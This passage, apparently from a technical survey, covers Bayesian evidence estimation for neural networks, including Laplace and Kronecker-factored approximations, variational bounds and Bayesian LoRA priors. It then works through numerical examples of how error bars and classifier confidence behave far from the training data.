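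The score that suits the question can still give the wrong answer. On a synthetic problem with 64 inputs and 500 training examples, Kirsch compared three misspecified Bayesian linear regressions with different prior widths and noise levels. The evidence did not identify the best predictor. The conditional score, computed by training on half of the available points and predicting the other half, identified it only once about 400 points were available. Kirsch concludes that each of these scores can fail when data are scarce and the model's assumptions are wrong, even in linear regression.

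Kirsch also found an error in the first version of the paper by Lotfi and colleagues. In a neural network experiment, their code had calculated an ordinary validation loss for networks trained on 80% of the data instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. They corrected the error and replied that it had affected one panel of one figure and that the new results were qualitatively the same. They also said they had never meant the conditional marginal likelihood to replace cross-validation. The two sides still disagree about whether the validation loss or the conditional marginal likelihood tracks test accuracy better in neural networks. Kirsch found that the validation loss does when predictions are first averaged over samples of the weights. Lotfi and colleagues, who did not average the predictions for the validation loss, found that the conditional marginal likelihood does.

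The error does not weaken Lotfi and colleagues' case against the evidence, because most of their experiments used exact calculations. In one that compared models built from waves, the evidence picked the better predictor with fewer than 50 data points and with more than 296, but the worse one in between. They had expected this pattern. With very few points, the prior still matters for prediction, so the evidence is a fair guide. With very many, the early terms are too small a share of the total to affect the ranking.

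## Estimating the evidence for large networks

Nobody can calculate the evidence exactly for a large neural network. MacKay's Gaussian approximation worked for networks with up to about a hundred weights. Modern networks have millions, and most researchers who train them choose the settings with validation data instead of the evidence.

### Why the exact integral is out of reach

Estimating the evidence by drawing weight settings from the prior and averaging the probabilities they give to the data is impractical for a large network, because almost no draw would fit. If the Occam factor is e^−1000, a modest penalty for a network with thousands of well-determined weights, it takes roughly e^1000 draws to find one setting that fits well.

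Sampling through a chain of intermediate distributions, as Barber and Bishop did on the robot arm, avoids this problem but is slow even for a small network. Lotfi and colleagues note that such methods usually need the gradient over the whole data set to correct each step. Most of them also give no gradient of the evidence with respect to α, so they are hard to use for tuning the prior.

The Gaussian approximation needs only one trained network and the Hessian at its trained weights. But for a million weights, the full Hessian would take up about 4 terabytes in single precision.

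### A cheaper Hessian

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, brought MacKay's method back by replacing the Hessian with something cheaper. For squared error, the second derivative of the data error has two parts:

∂²E_D/∂w_i∂w_j = Σ (∂y/∂w_i)(∂y/∂w_j) + Σ (y − t) ∂²y/∂w_i∂w_j

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first sum and drops the second, in which the residuals y − t multiply the second derivatives of the network's output. Near a good fit the residuals are small and have mixed signs, so the dropped terms tend to cancel. Without them, the data's part of the curvature can't be negative, so the determinant stays positive even if training has not reached a minimum.

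The approximation is also the exact Hessian of a model that, like MacKay's interpolation models, is linear in its weights. The model's basis functions are the derivatives ∂y/∂w_i at the trained weights. For classification, the approximation includes a factor for the curvature of the log likelihood with respect to the network's outputs.

When the data set is small, a matrix identity gives the same determinant from a matrix with one row per target value. With 37 readings, that matrix is 37 × 37 no matter how many weights the network has. With 50,000 images in ten classes, it would have 500,000 rows, so Immer and colleagues approximate further. They ignore correlations between layers and split each layer's curvature into two small matrices.

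The split works because the derivative of the output with respect to one weight is a product. One factor is the value entering the weight, and the other is the sensitivity of the output to the unit that the weight feeds. The layer's curvature is therefore a sum over examples of an input part times a sensitivity part. The Kronecker-factored approximation replaces the average of these products by the product of the two averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with 10^12. If their eigenvalues are q_i and w_j, then

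det A ≈ product over layers, and over all i and j, of (q_i w_j + α_l)

where α_l is the regularising constant of layer l.

Suppose one matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and the other has 10 and 0.5. The eigenvalues for the layer's four weights are then 40, 10, 2 and 0.5. At α = 1 the determinant is 41 × 11 × 3 × 1.5, or about 2,030, and γ is 2.88. At α = 0.5 the determinant is about 1,063, and computing it takes only four additions and three multiplications because the eigenvalues have not changed.

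Researchers who use these factors for other purposes often add √α to each matrix separately, a practice called damping. In the example, damping raises the largest term at α = 1 from 41 to (4 + 1)(10 + 1) = 55, so the prior distorts the data's curvature. Immer and colleagues found that damping lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points, and they left it out.

### Setting the constants during training

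The algorithm alternates between the weights and the constants:

1. Train the weights as usual on M = αE_W + βE_D, for one or more passes through the data, with the constants fixed.
2. Calculate the curvature factors at the current weights and, from them, the log evidence.
3. Hold the weights and the factors fixed, and move the constants uphill on the log evidence in small gradient steps.
4. Return to the weights.

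In the image experiments, Immer and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data. After every tenth pass they calculated the curvature once and took 100 gradient steps on the constants. Training took about twice as long as one ordinary run, so cross-validation could have tried only two settings in the same time. Each layer had its own α, and the largest networks had about 400 constants, far too many for a grid search.

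The method applies the Laplace formula during training, although the formula assumes that the weights are already at a minimum of M. A correction exists, but it amounts to assuming that the weights take one full Newton step, which typically overshoots in neural networks. Immer and colleagues tried the correction, got worse results, and dropped it.

### The comparison with cross-validation

The table gives test accuracy in percent. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, FashionMNIST of pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a residual network is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. The "diagonal" column gives results for an approximation that ignores all correlations between weights.

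| Data and network | Cross-validation | Evidence, Kronecker | Evidence, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.22 | 98.38 | 97.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.40 | 99.46 | 99.45 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.09 | 89.83 | 85.72 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.39 | 92.06 | 91.69 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41 | 80.46 | 80.17 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.73 | 86.11 | 85.82 |

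The Kronecker version did better than cross-validation in every row, by up to 3 points. The last row is not quite a test against cross-validation, because its baseline used published settings. None of the rows includes data augmentation, the practice of training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images. With augmentation, an ordinary residual network was as accurate as one trained using the evidence, but its probabilities were less reliable. Augmentation also complicates the evidence, because copies of an image are not independent observations. Immer and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the log likelihood by 5.

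On eight small regression problems, the evidence matched or beat cross-validation on six. It failed badly on the yacht problem, where the average negative log probability of a test point was 1.01 with cross-validation, 1.48 with the Kronecker factors and 5.89 with the full Gauss-Newton matrix. Because the full matrix did worse than the factored one, factoring probably did not cause the failure.

The evidence estimates are much less accurate than the settings they lead to. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the two versions give log evidences of −0.967 and −1.359 per training image. Over 50,000 images the gap is about 20,000 nats, yet the trained networks differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy. Both versions rank the residual network above the convolutional one, by about 12,500 and 24,000 nats. These figures are meaningless as odds but may still rank the networks usefully.

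### Ranking architectures

To test this, Immer and colleagues trained about 40 networks on each of three data sets, used the evidence to set the constants, and ranked the networks by evidence and by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, they used convolutional and residual networks with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on both data sets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.69 on FashionMNIST, where the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

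A correlation of 0.97 is easier to get if the networks differ greatly. A network of width 2 is obviously worse than one of width 64, and a score can rank all such pairs correctly and still be little help in choosing between two good networks.

Lotfi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the Kronecker-factored estimate. They first held α fixed for all the networks instead of tuning it. At α = 100, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. The correlation weakened as α fell and then became increasingly negative, so at α = 0.001 networks with higher evidence tended to have lower test accuracy. The test accuracies, averaged over 20 samples from the approximate posterior, hardly changed with α.

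The reversal follows from the conditions for the best α. When ln α falls by one unit, the log evidence falls by ½(γ − 2αE_W), which is zero at the best α and close to ½γ far below it. There, each tenfold reduction in α lowers the log evidence by about 1.15γ nats, which is 1,150 nats for a network with γ = 1,000 and 11,500 for one with γ = 10,000, though the predictions of both stay nearly the same. When α is small enough, the networks with the highest evidence are mostly those in which the data determine the fewest directions, but on these images the larger networks usually predict better.

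Lotfi and colleagues then tuned α using Immer and colleagues' procedure, and the correlation became positive again. It was higher with one α per layer than with a single α for the whole network. With a single α, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks. It was positive overall only because the residual networks had both higher evidence and higher accuracy.

The results at fixed α do little to undermine MacKay's method, which does not involve comparing models under an arbitrary prior. The result with a single tuned α is more serious, because that is the basic form of the method. The same thing happened on the robot arm problem, where the evidence correlated with the test error only after MacKay gave each group of weights its own α. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no rule for how many constants are enough. A researcher can see from the training data that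 adding constants raises the evidence, but not whether the ranking of models has become reliable.

The conditional marginal likelihood, calculated from an 80–20 split of the training data, correlated positively with test accuracy at every α. The largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, did not follow this trend. Rescaling their outputs to correct the overconfidence brought them closer to it.

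### Many peaks and one Gaussian

Part of the trouble with weak priors comes from the Gaussian approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues show this with a model that has one parameter, w. The data are Gaussian with mean sin(w) and standard deviation 1, and the prior on w is uniform between −a and a. Because the sine repeats every 2π, shifting w by any multiple of 2π leaves the fit unchanged.

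Suppose there are 100 readings that average 0.5. The best-fitting values are π/6, 5π/6 and their repeats, and each peak has an effective width of about 0.29. The table compares the true Occam factor with the one-peak estimate.

| Prior range for w | Peaks inside it | True Occam factor | One-peak estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −π to π | 2 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| −10π to 10π | 20 | 0.092 | 0.0046 |
| −100π to 100π | 200 | 0.092 | 0.00046 |

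Widening the prior tenfold brings in ten times as many peaks, so the true evidence stays the same, but the one-peak estimate falls by a factor of ten. A researcher who trusted that estimate would conclude that the data favour a narrow prior. MacKay's factor of H! × 2^H for symmetric copies does not correct this error, because those copies all lie at the same distance from zero and their number does not depend on the prior's width.

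The example shows that the error exists, but not how large it is in real networks. The size depends on how many more good solutions the prior covers as it widens, which is hard to measure.

If the peaks are known, a Gaussian can be fitted to each. In *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026) weight each Gaussian by the height of its peak divided by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian there. Up to a common factor, this weight is MacKay's formula for the evidence of a single solution, and adding the terms for the sine example restores the constant evidence. They prove that the error of the mixture shrinks like 1/√n as the amount of data n grows. They also use the mixture as a starting point for exact sampling, by drawing settings from it and reweighting each one to correct the error in its probability under the mixture.

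The bound contains the factor d^(3/2)/√n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this factor is about 4.5 million, but the distance being bounded can never exceed 1.41. The method also needs a complete list of peaks, which nobody can supply for a large network.

Even a single peak may not look like a Gaussian, because the weight settings with low error often lie along a curved valley that an ellipsoid soon leaves. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, starts from one trained network, takes short steps along the valley, and samples around each stopping point in the directions where the error curves most. On CIFAR-100 this cut the calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.013. Temperature scaling, which divides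 the network's outputs by one constant fitted to validation data, reached 0.028.

On the much larger ImageNet data set, David's method reduced the calibration error in all ten tests, but temperature scaling reduced it more. Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from the spread around the original network, and little came from following the valley. The method improves predictions from one region of the posterior but does not estimate how much probability that region holds, so it does not give a better estimate of the evidence. It sets its prior with a conventional evidence calculation on 5,000 examples, then sets the spread using validation data.

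### The variational bound

A different approach replaces the posterior by a simpler distribution q, usually a Gaussian, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. Putting q in place of the posterior in the exact expression for the log evidence gives a lower bound:

log P(D | H) ≥ (average of log P(D | w, H) over q) − (information gained in moving from the prior to q)

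Machine learning researchers call this bound the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between the bound and the log evidence measures how badly q matches the posterior, and it is zero if they are identical. Training can raise the bound by adjusting q, α and β together. Unlike the Laplace estimate, the bound depends on a whole region of weight space instead of the curvature at one point, which helps if the posterior is irregular. But optimizing the bound takes many passes through the data, while the Laplace estimate can be computed after any finished training run.

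The bound penalises information gained from the data, much as the Occam factor does, but it falls short of the log evidence by an amount that depends on α. For two weights whose data curvature is 99 in all four entries of the matrix, the Hessian at α = 1 is the earlier example, with 100 on the diagonal and 99 elsewhere. If q ignores correlations, the smallest possible shortfall is 1.96 nats at α = 1, 0.87 at α = 10 and 0.14 at α = 100. The bound is loosest for weak priors, so maximising it tends to choose an α that is too large.

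Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, prove a result of this kind for linear regression. They show that a lower signal-to-noise ratio, which is proportional to β/α in MacKay's notation, always gives a larger training error. If q has no correlations, each round of updates makes the signal smaller and the noise larger than exact inference would. The model then underfits, even if it starts from the right constants.

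In the two-weight example, the data depend on the sum of the weights. At α = 1, the variance of this sum is 0.02 under q when it should be 0.01. The update for the noise adds this variance to the squared residuals, so the noise estimate comes out too high. The error bar on each weight is still too small, which a q without correlations is known for.

Harvey and colleagues checked the result on data sets of 20 points, using a model with 1,024 basis functions and a known signal-to-noise ratio. Adding a low-rank matrix to q's diagonal covariance, which allows some correlations, reduced the underfitting but did not remove it until the rank reached 1,024. A purely low-rank q, with almost no spread in the remaining directions, overfitted. Also learning the width of the prior removed the overfitting but not the underfitting.

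The proofs cover only linear regression, and the error shrinks as data accumulate. But a q without correlations is popular for deep networks because it needs little computation, and the Laplace estimate with a diagonal Hessian has exactly the same shortfall in the two-weight example. This shortfall may be why the diagonal version of Immer and colleagues' method reached 85.7% accuracy on FashionMNIST with a fully connected network, against 89.8% with the Kronecker factors.

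### Priors for fine-tuning language models

Evidence estimates are also used in fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a small data set for a particular task. With few examples, the model easily becomes overconfident, and holding some back for validation leaves even fewer for training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices. Only the thin matrices are trained, so the Bayesian calculation covers far fewer parameters.

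Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to low-rank corrections to the weights of LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The corrections had about 6 million parameters, whose full Hessian would have 3.6 × 10^13 entries. Even with Kronecker factors, one of the two is about as large as the original weight matrix, so they compressed it. They fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, chose α by the evidence, and used the resulting posterior to make the predictions less confident. The method needs no validation set and remains a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text.

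However, the evidence seems to set this prior badly. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on four text classification tasks with 64 to 4,096 examples. They set the prior using the evidence, a validation search, and a formula of their own. In all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, the model gave the test data a higher probability with their formula than with the evidence.

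A possible reason is that MacKay's condition for α, γ divided by the sum of the squared weights, relies on the prior to keep the undetermined weights close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such prior, so those weights stay near their random starting values or drift. Suppose 50 determined weights have squares that add up to 50, which gives α = 1. If 950 undetermined weights add another 950 to the sum, α drops to 0.05, and the posterior becomes far too wide in the directions the data don't determine.

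Their formula sets θ, the prior variance of each entry in the correction, before any fine-tuning. Under the prior, the same random correction applies to every example, so the original model's errors on different examples should be correlated. To a first approximation, the expected product of two errors is θ times the inner product of the two examples' gradients. Errors of 0.6 and 0.5 with an inner product of 100, for example, suggest θ = 0.003. The formula combines all pairs by least squares. The evidence is the probability of the labels under the same prior predictions, so both methods measure how well the prior predicts the data, but the formula does this at the original weights and doesn't need a fine-tuned solution.

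The calculation took at most 40 seconds, against 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. A validation search did better by 0.03 to 0.09 nats per test example. Applying temperature scaling to the formula's predictions reduced the gap to at most 0.01 nats with 256 or more examples, but this also needs validation data. The formula did worse as the thin matrices became wider. It predicts that the best prior precision is inversely proportional to the square root of their width, but the value that worked best on validation data was almost inversely proportional to the width itself.

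### A prediction as a ratio of two evidences

Another recent method uses the Laplace estimate to quantify the uncertainty of predictions rather than to rank models. By the product rule, the probability of a new reading given the data is the evidence for the data with the new reading added, divided by the evidence for the data alone. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this to the model's own prediction. They add the prediction to the training set as if it were an observation, refit, and calculate the change in the log evidence, which has three parts, from the likelihood, the prior and the curvature.

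For example, the constant fitted to the readings 2 and 3, with α = β = 1, has a most probable value of 1.67 and a Hessian of 3. Adding a third reading of 1.67 leaves the estimate, and therefore the prior term, unchanged. The likelihood term changes the log evidence by −0.919, the log density of a perfectly predicted reading with noise of standard deviation 1. The Hessian rises to 4, which adds ½ log(3/4), or −0.144. The total, −1.063, is exactly the log density of the new reading under the correct predictive distribution, a Gaussian with variance 1⅓, so the Hessian term accounts for the uncertainty about the constant.

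In a neural network, a prediction that greatly changes the fit or the curvature gets a low probability and so is marked as uncertain. Refitting the network for every prediction would be slow, so Rodemann and colleagues also give an approximation that avoids it. On simulated and real regression problems, their predictions were better calibrated than those of the usual Laplace method. They tested only regression. The method gives the density at the predicted value, not a full distribution around it.

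## How error bars are calculated and how they behave far from the data

After fitting a model, one can also use its Hessian to calculate how uncertain its predictions are. MacKay drew this uncertainty as error bars extending one standard deviation to either side of his curves. The error bars assume that the model is correct, and their size depends more on that assumption the further an input lies from the data.

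### From the parameters to the prediction

With fixed basis functions, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on w_MP with covariance matrix A⁻¹. Let φ be the list of the basis functions' values at an input x. If the true parameters differ from w_MP by Δw, the true curve at x differs from the fitted one by φᵀΔw. Squaring this difference and averaging over the posterior gives

variance of y(x) = φᵀ A⁻¹ φ

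because A⁻¹ is the average of ΔwΔwᵀ. A parameter that the data leave undetermined adds nothing to the error bar at an input where its basis function is zero.

A network's output is not linear in its weights. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, assumes that the posterior is narrow enough for the output to change almost linearly across it:

y(x; w) ≈ y(x; w_MP) + gᵀΔw

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w_MP. The same averaging then gives a variance of gᵀA⁻¹g. For fixed basis functions g is simply φ, so the formula for networks includes the other one.

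The linear approximation can fail. Suppose a network computes v tanh(ux), and the most probable values of u and v are both zero. The derivatives of the output with respect to u and v are then both zero, so the formula gives an error bar of zero at every input, however wide the posterior is.

### The curve and the scatter around it

These error bars describe uncertainty about the curve, and MacKay warns against confusing them with the scatter of readings around it. A new reading also contains noise, so its variance is

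1/β + φᵀ A⁻¹ φ

When a constant is fitted to the readings 2, 3 and 4 with α = β = 1, its error bar is 0.5. The error bar on a fourth reading is √1.25, or 1.12, because it also includes the noise. More data shrink the uncertainty about the curve towards zero but do not reduce the noise. After 100 readings at one input with noise of standard deviation 0.2, the error bar is about 0.02 on the curve at that input and 0.201 on the next reading.

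Williams, Qazaz and colleagues prove in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* that, when the basis functions are fixed, an additional data point never widens the error bar anywhere. A single data point reduces the variance of the curve at its input to below the noise variance. If the prior standard deviation of the curve is 1 and that of the noise is 0.2, one data point cuts the error bar there from 1 to 0.196. The variance of the curve averaged over the N training inputs is γ/(Nβ), so a model with more effective parameters (γ) has wider error bars on average at those inputs.

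The readings do not appear in φᵀA⁻¹φ. They affect the error bars only through α and β, so a surprising reading does not widen the error bar around it. In MacKay's fit to data set X, the error bars widen where the points are sparse, but not near a point that the curve misses badly. His model is built from bump-shaped basis functions and does not allow for sudden jumps, so it treats that point as an improbable outlier.

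Using a single β for all inputs causes a similar problem. Suppose most of the data lie in one region and have little noise, but one reading lies far away. The model assumes the noise is equally small there, and the total variance near that reading falls below 2/β. Williams and colleagues point out that a single reading gives almost no information about the noise around it, so the error bar there should be much wider.

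They also found that, where data are dense, the variance of the curve is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training inputs. They checked this with Gaussian, sigmoid and polynomial basis functions and with a small network, and the relationship held closely in all four cases. The approximation breaks down where data are sparse, so the error bars are not a reliable general detector of unfamiliar inputs. Where the approximation holds, noise usually contributes far more to the error bars than uncertainty about the curve does.

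### A line and a bump

Two models with one parameter each show what happens outside the data. One is a line, y = wx, and the other is a bump, y = w exp(−x²/2). In both, the prior on w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the line is fitted to ten data points whose squared inputs sum to 4, with β = 25. The Hessian is 1 + 25 × 4 = 101, so the error bar on w is 1/√101, or 0.0995. The error bar on the line is x times as large, which is 0.10 at x = 1 and about 1.0 at x = 10.

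In the bump model, the error bar on w cannot exceed its prior value of 1, whatever the data, so the error bar on the curve is at most exp(−x²/2). That is 0.011 at x = 3 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at x = 10. The model therefore predicts a value of practically zero at x = 10 with almost no uncertainty, even before any data are collected. If the true curve were a line of slope 1, a reading there would be about 10, which is 50 noise standard deviations from the model's prediction.

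The line's wider error bar can also miss the true value. Suppose the true curve is sin x and the ten inputs are all at 0.63 or −0.63. On average the fitted slope is 0.92, so the line predicts 9.2 ± 1.0 at x = 10, where the true value is −0.5. The error bar covers only uncertainty about the slope, and ten points that close to zero cannot show that the curve bends.

The error bars also affect which data a researcher collects next. A new reading at x reduces the uncertainty about the parameters by ½ log(1 + βφᵀA⁻¹φ) nats. At x = 10 this is 1.6 nats for the line and nothing for the bump. A researcher who believed the bump model would therefore never take a reading there and so never find out that the model was wrong. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* discusses three criteria of this kind. MacKay acknowledges that their main weakness may be that they all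 assume a correct set of hypotheses.

### Other curves and networks

In every model with fixed basis functions, the error bars cannot be wider than the prior allows, because data can only reduce the prior variance. Williams and colleagues show that if the curve's value at some input has zero prior covariance with its values at all the training inputs, the variance at that input stays at its prior value. The table shows how several models behave far from their data.

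| Model | Fitted curve far from the data | Change in the error bar at ten times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of Gaussian bumps | Falls to zero | Falls to practically zero |
| Gaussian bumps centred at every input (a Gaussian process) | Falls to zero | None: it stays at the prior standard deviation |
| Network of tanh units | Levels off | None: it levels off too |
| Straight line or ReLU network | Straight line | 10 times as wide |
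| Cubic spline | Straight line | About 32 times as wide |
| Cubic polynomial | Cubic curve | 1,000 times as wide |

Far from the data, a polynomial's error bar grows like its highest power of x. The variance of a cubic spline grows as the cube of the distance, so its error bar grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, when the distance increases tenfold. MacKay instead built his splines from sine and cosine waves, so the curve and its error bars repeat after one period of the slowest wave. One full period away from the data, the error bars are as narrow as they are among the data.

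The finite set of bumps is the riskiest model in the table. MacKay's 60 bumps were evenly spaced, so the error bar could widen in a gap between data points, but it shrinks to zero beyond the last bump. The relevance vector machine, which typically centres a basis function on every training input and gives each its own α, has the same defect. In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela report that its uncertainty gets smaller farther from the training cases. They propose adding a basis function at the input where one wants a prediction. In the earlier example, a second bump centred at x = 10, also with prior standard deviation 1, would restore the error bar there to 1.0. The drawback is that this method uses a slightly different model for every prediction.

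Consider a network with one tanh unit, v tanh(ux + b) + c. Far from the data, tanh is almost flat and close to 1 or −1, so the output's derivatives with respect to u and b approach 0 and its derivative with respect to v approaches 1 or −1. The derivative with respect to c is always 1. If v and c each have an error bar of 0.1 and are uncorrelated, the network's error bar levels off at about 0.14.

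Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and the input itself when it is positive. Each unit puts a kink in the function, so a network with finitely many units has finitely many linear pieces. Beyond the last kink, the output follows a straight line and the error bar grows in proportion to the distance from the data, as it does for y = wx.

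Error bars can also be too narrow between groups of data. Suppose a line with an unknown height and slope, each with prior standard deviation 1, has five readings at x = −1 and five at x = 1, with β = 25. Its error bar is 0.089 at the readings but only 0.063 halfway between them, so it is narrowest where there is no data. A network can bend in the gap, so its error bars should be wider there. But *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that networks trained with the variational bound often underestimate the uncertainty between separate clusters. To preserve uncertainty wherever observations are missing, the paper puts the prior on the unknown distribution of the data instead of on the weights.

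### Moderated outputs for classification

A network that sorts inputs into two classes converts its activation a into a probability with the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a). An activation of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and 4 gives 98%. Uncertainty in the weights makes the activation uncertain, with variance s² = gᵀA⁻¹g. The Bayesian prediction is the average of σ(a) over a Gaussian with mean a_MP and variance s².

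This integral has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The logistic function looks much like the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, Φ, and the two have the same slope at zero if one uses Φ(a√(π/8)). This is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable z is less than a√(π/8). If a is Gaussian too, then z − a√(π/8) is also Gaussian, with mean −a_MP√(π/8) and variance 1 + πs²/8. The average is the probability that this difference is negative. Changing Φ back into σ gives

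P(class 1) ≈ σ( a_MP / √(1 + πs²/8) )

MacKay called the result the moderated output. For example, an activation of 4 with a variance of 16 is divided by √(1 + 16π/8) ≈ 2.70, which shrinks it to 1.48 and lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.81. As the variance goes to infinity with the activation fixed, the probability goes to 0.5.

Moderation never moves a probability across 0.5, because it only divides the activation by a positive number. It therefore matters when a decision depends on more than which class is more likely, for example if a doctor operates only when the probability of disease exceeds 90%.

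The bump looks much better in classification. In regression, a curve that falls to zero with a tiny error bar amounts to a confident prediction that the reading is near zero, which may be wrong. In classification, the output is an activation, and an activation of zero means a probability of one half, which is what an uninformed classifier should give.

### ReLU classifiers far from their data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes more confident far from its training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes one linear function per class in each. A ray from the origin through any input x eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant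 rate, so the class with the highest rate gains a growing lead over the others.

The softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, depends exponentially on these leads. Suppose the scores of two classes rise by 1.2 and 1.0 per unit of distance. The leading class then has a probability of 0.55 at distance 1, 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.999999998 at distance 100. By the theorem, the confidence tends to 1 for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same linear function, apart from the constant, in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

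Temperature scaling does not prevent overconfidence far from the data, since dividing all the scores by 10 lets the network reach the same confidence ten times further out. Letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low does not help either, because its confidence there is high.

Hein and colleagues also proved that the class probabilities from a network of Gaussian bumps become nearly equal far from the training data, and they calculated how far is enough. With bumps of the form exp(−r²), ten classes, and weights that differ by a total of at most 100 between any two classes, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 at inputs more than 2.6 units from every training example.

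The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues note, however, that the same technique can still find confident predictions for images far from the training set. To counter this, they also trained on noise images, penalizing confidence on those images and on the nearby inputs where the network was most confident.

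### A little uncertainty in the weights

The theorem concerns a network with a single setting of the weights. What a Gaussian over the weights changes is easiest to see with one input and an activation of wx. Let w have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. As x grows, the mean activation and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio stays constant. The moderated output therefore tends to σ(1/(0.5 × 0.627)), or 0.96, instead of 1. (The exact average tends to the probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.977.)

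Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved this for ReLU classifiers with two classes and any number of inputs, using the approximation for moderated outputs. It is enough to put a Gaussian on the weights of the last layer and leave the rest of the network as trained. If the last layer's weights have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then the confidence far away is at most

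σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min/8) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean vector and λ_min is the smallest variance in any direction. A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all the weights. The Gaussian need not be a posterior. The proof uses only its shape, so the bound does not show that the uncertainty is right.

The bound is below 1 but may be very close to it. With ‖μ‖ = 2, it is 0.96 if the smallest standard deviation is 1, but about 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ if the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, which is too close to 1 to be useful. The theorem alone therefore doesn't justify the word "fixes" in the paper's title, and how much the Gaussian helps depends on how wide it is.

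Kristiadi and colleagues also show that the confidence falls as the prior variance, 1/α, rises. A very large variance would lower the confidence on familiar inputs too. They therefore chose the variance by rewarding high probabilities for the correct labels on validation images and low confidence on random noise. They rejected using the likelihood of validation data alone, because it accounts only for inputs close to the training data. The evidence has the same limitation, because it is computed from the training data.

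Kristiadi and colleagues trained each network to distinguish two easily confused classes from one of four image collections. They then tested it on noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100, far outside the range of real images. The table gives the average confidence in percent, where 50 is ideal for the noise. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Test images, ordinary network | Test images, Gaussian last layer | Noise, ordinary network | Noise, Gaussian last layer |
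|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The Gaussian layer brought confidence on noise close to one half in three of four cases. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images by 19 to 28 points, although moderation leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

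The proof does not cover more than two classes, and experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise images scaled by 2,000, a CIFAR-10 network with a Gaussian last layer had an average confidence of 17%, close to the ideal 10%, but the corresponding MNIST network's confidence was still 99.9%. A Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all the layers reduced the MNIST figure to 56%, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version.

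### Adding uncertainty that grows faster

The confidence levels off above one half because the mean activation and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. A second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, makes the standard deviation grow faster. It adds infinitely many ReLU units with kinks spaced evenly outwards from the origin and random weights with mean zero. An input further from the origin has passed more kinks, and each one adds another uncertain change of slope. The added variance grows cubically, like that of a spline. At distance x it is ρ²x³/3, where ρ² sets its overall size.

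For an activation wx with w = 1 ± 0.1, the moderated output without the extra units is 0.9998 at x = 10 and tends to 0.9999999 as x grows. With the extra units and ρ = 1, it is 0.70 at x = 10 and 0.57 at x = 100, and it tends to one half. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the class probabilities also become uniform in this limit when there are more than two classes.

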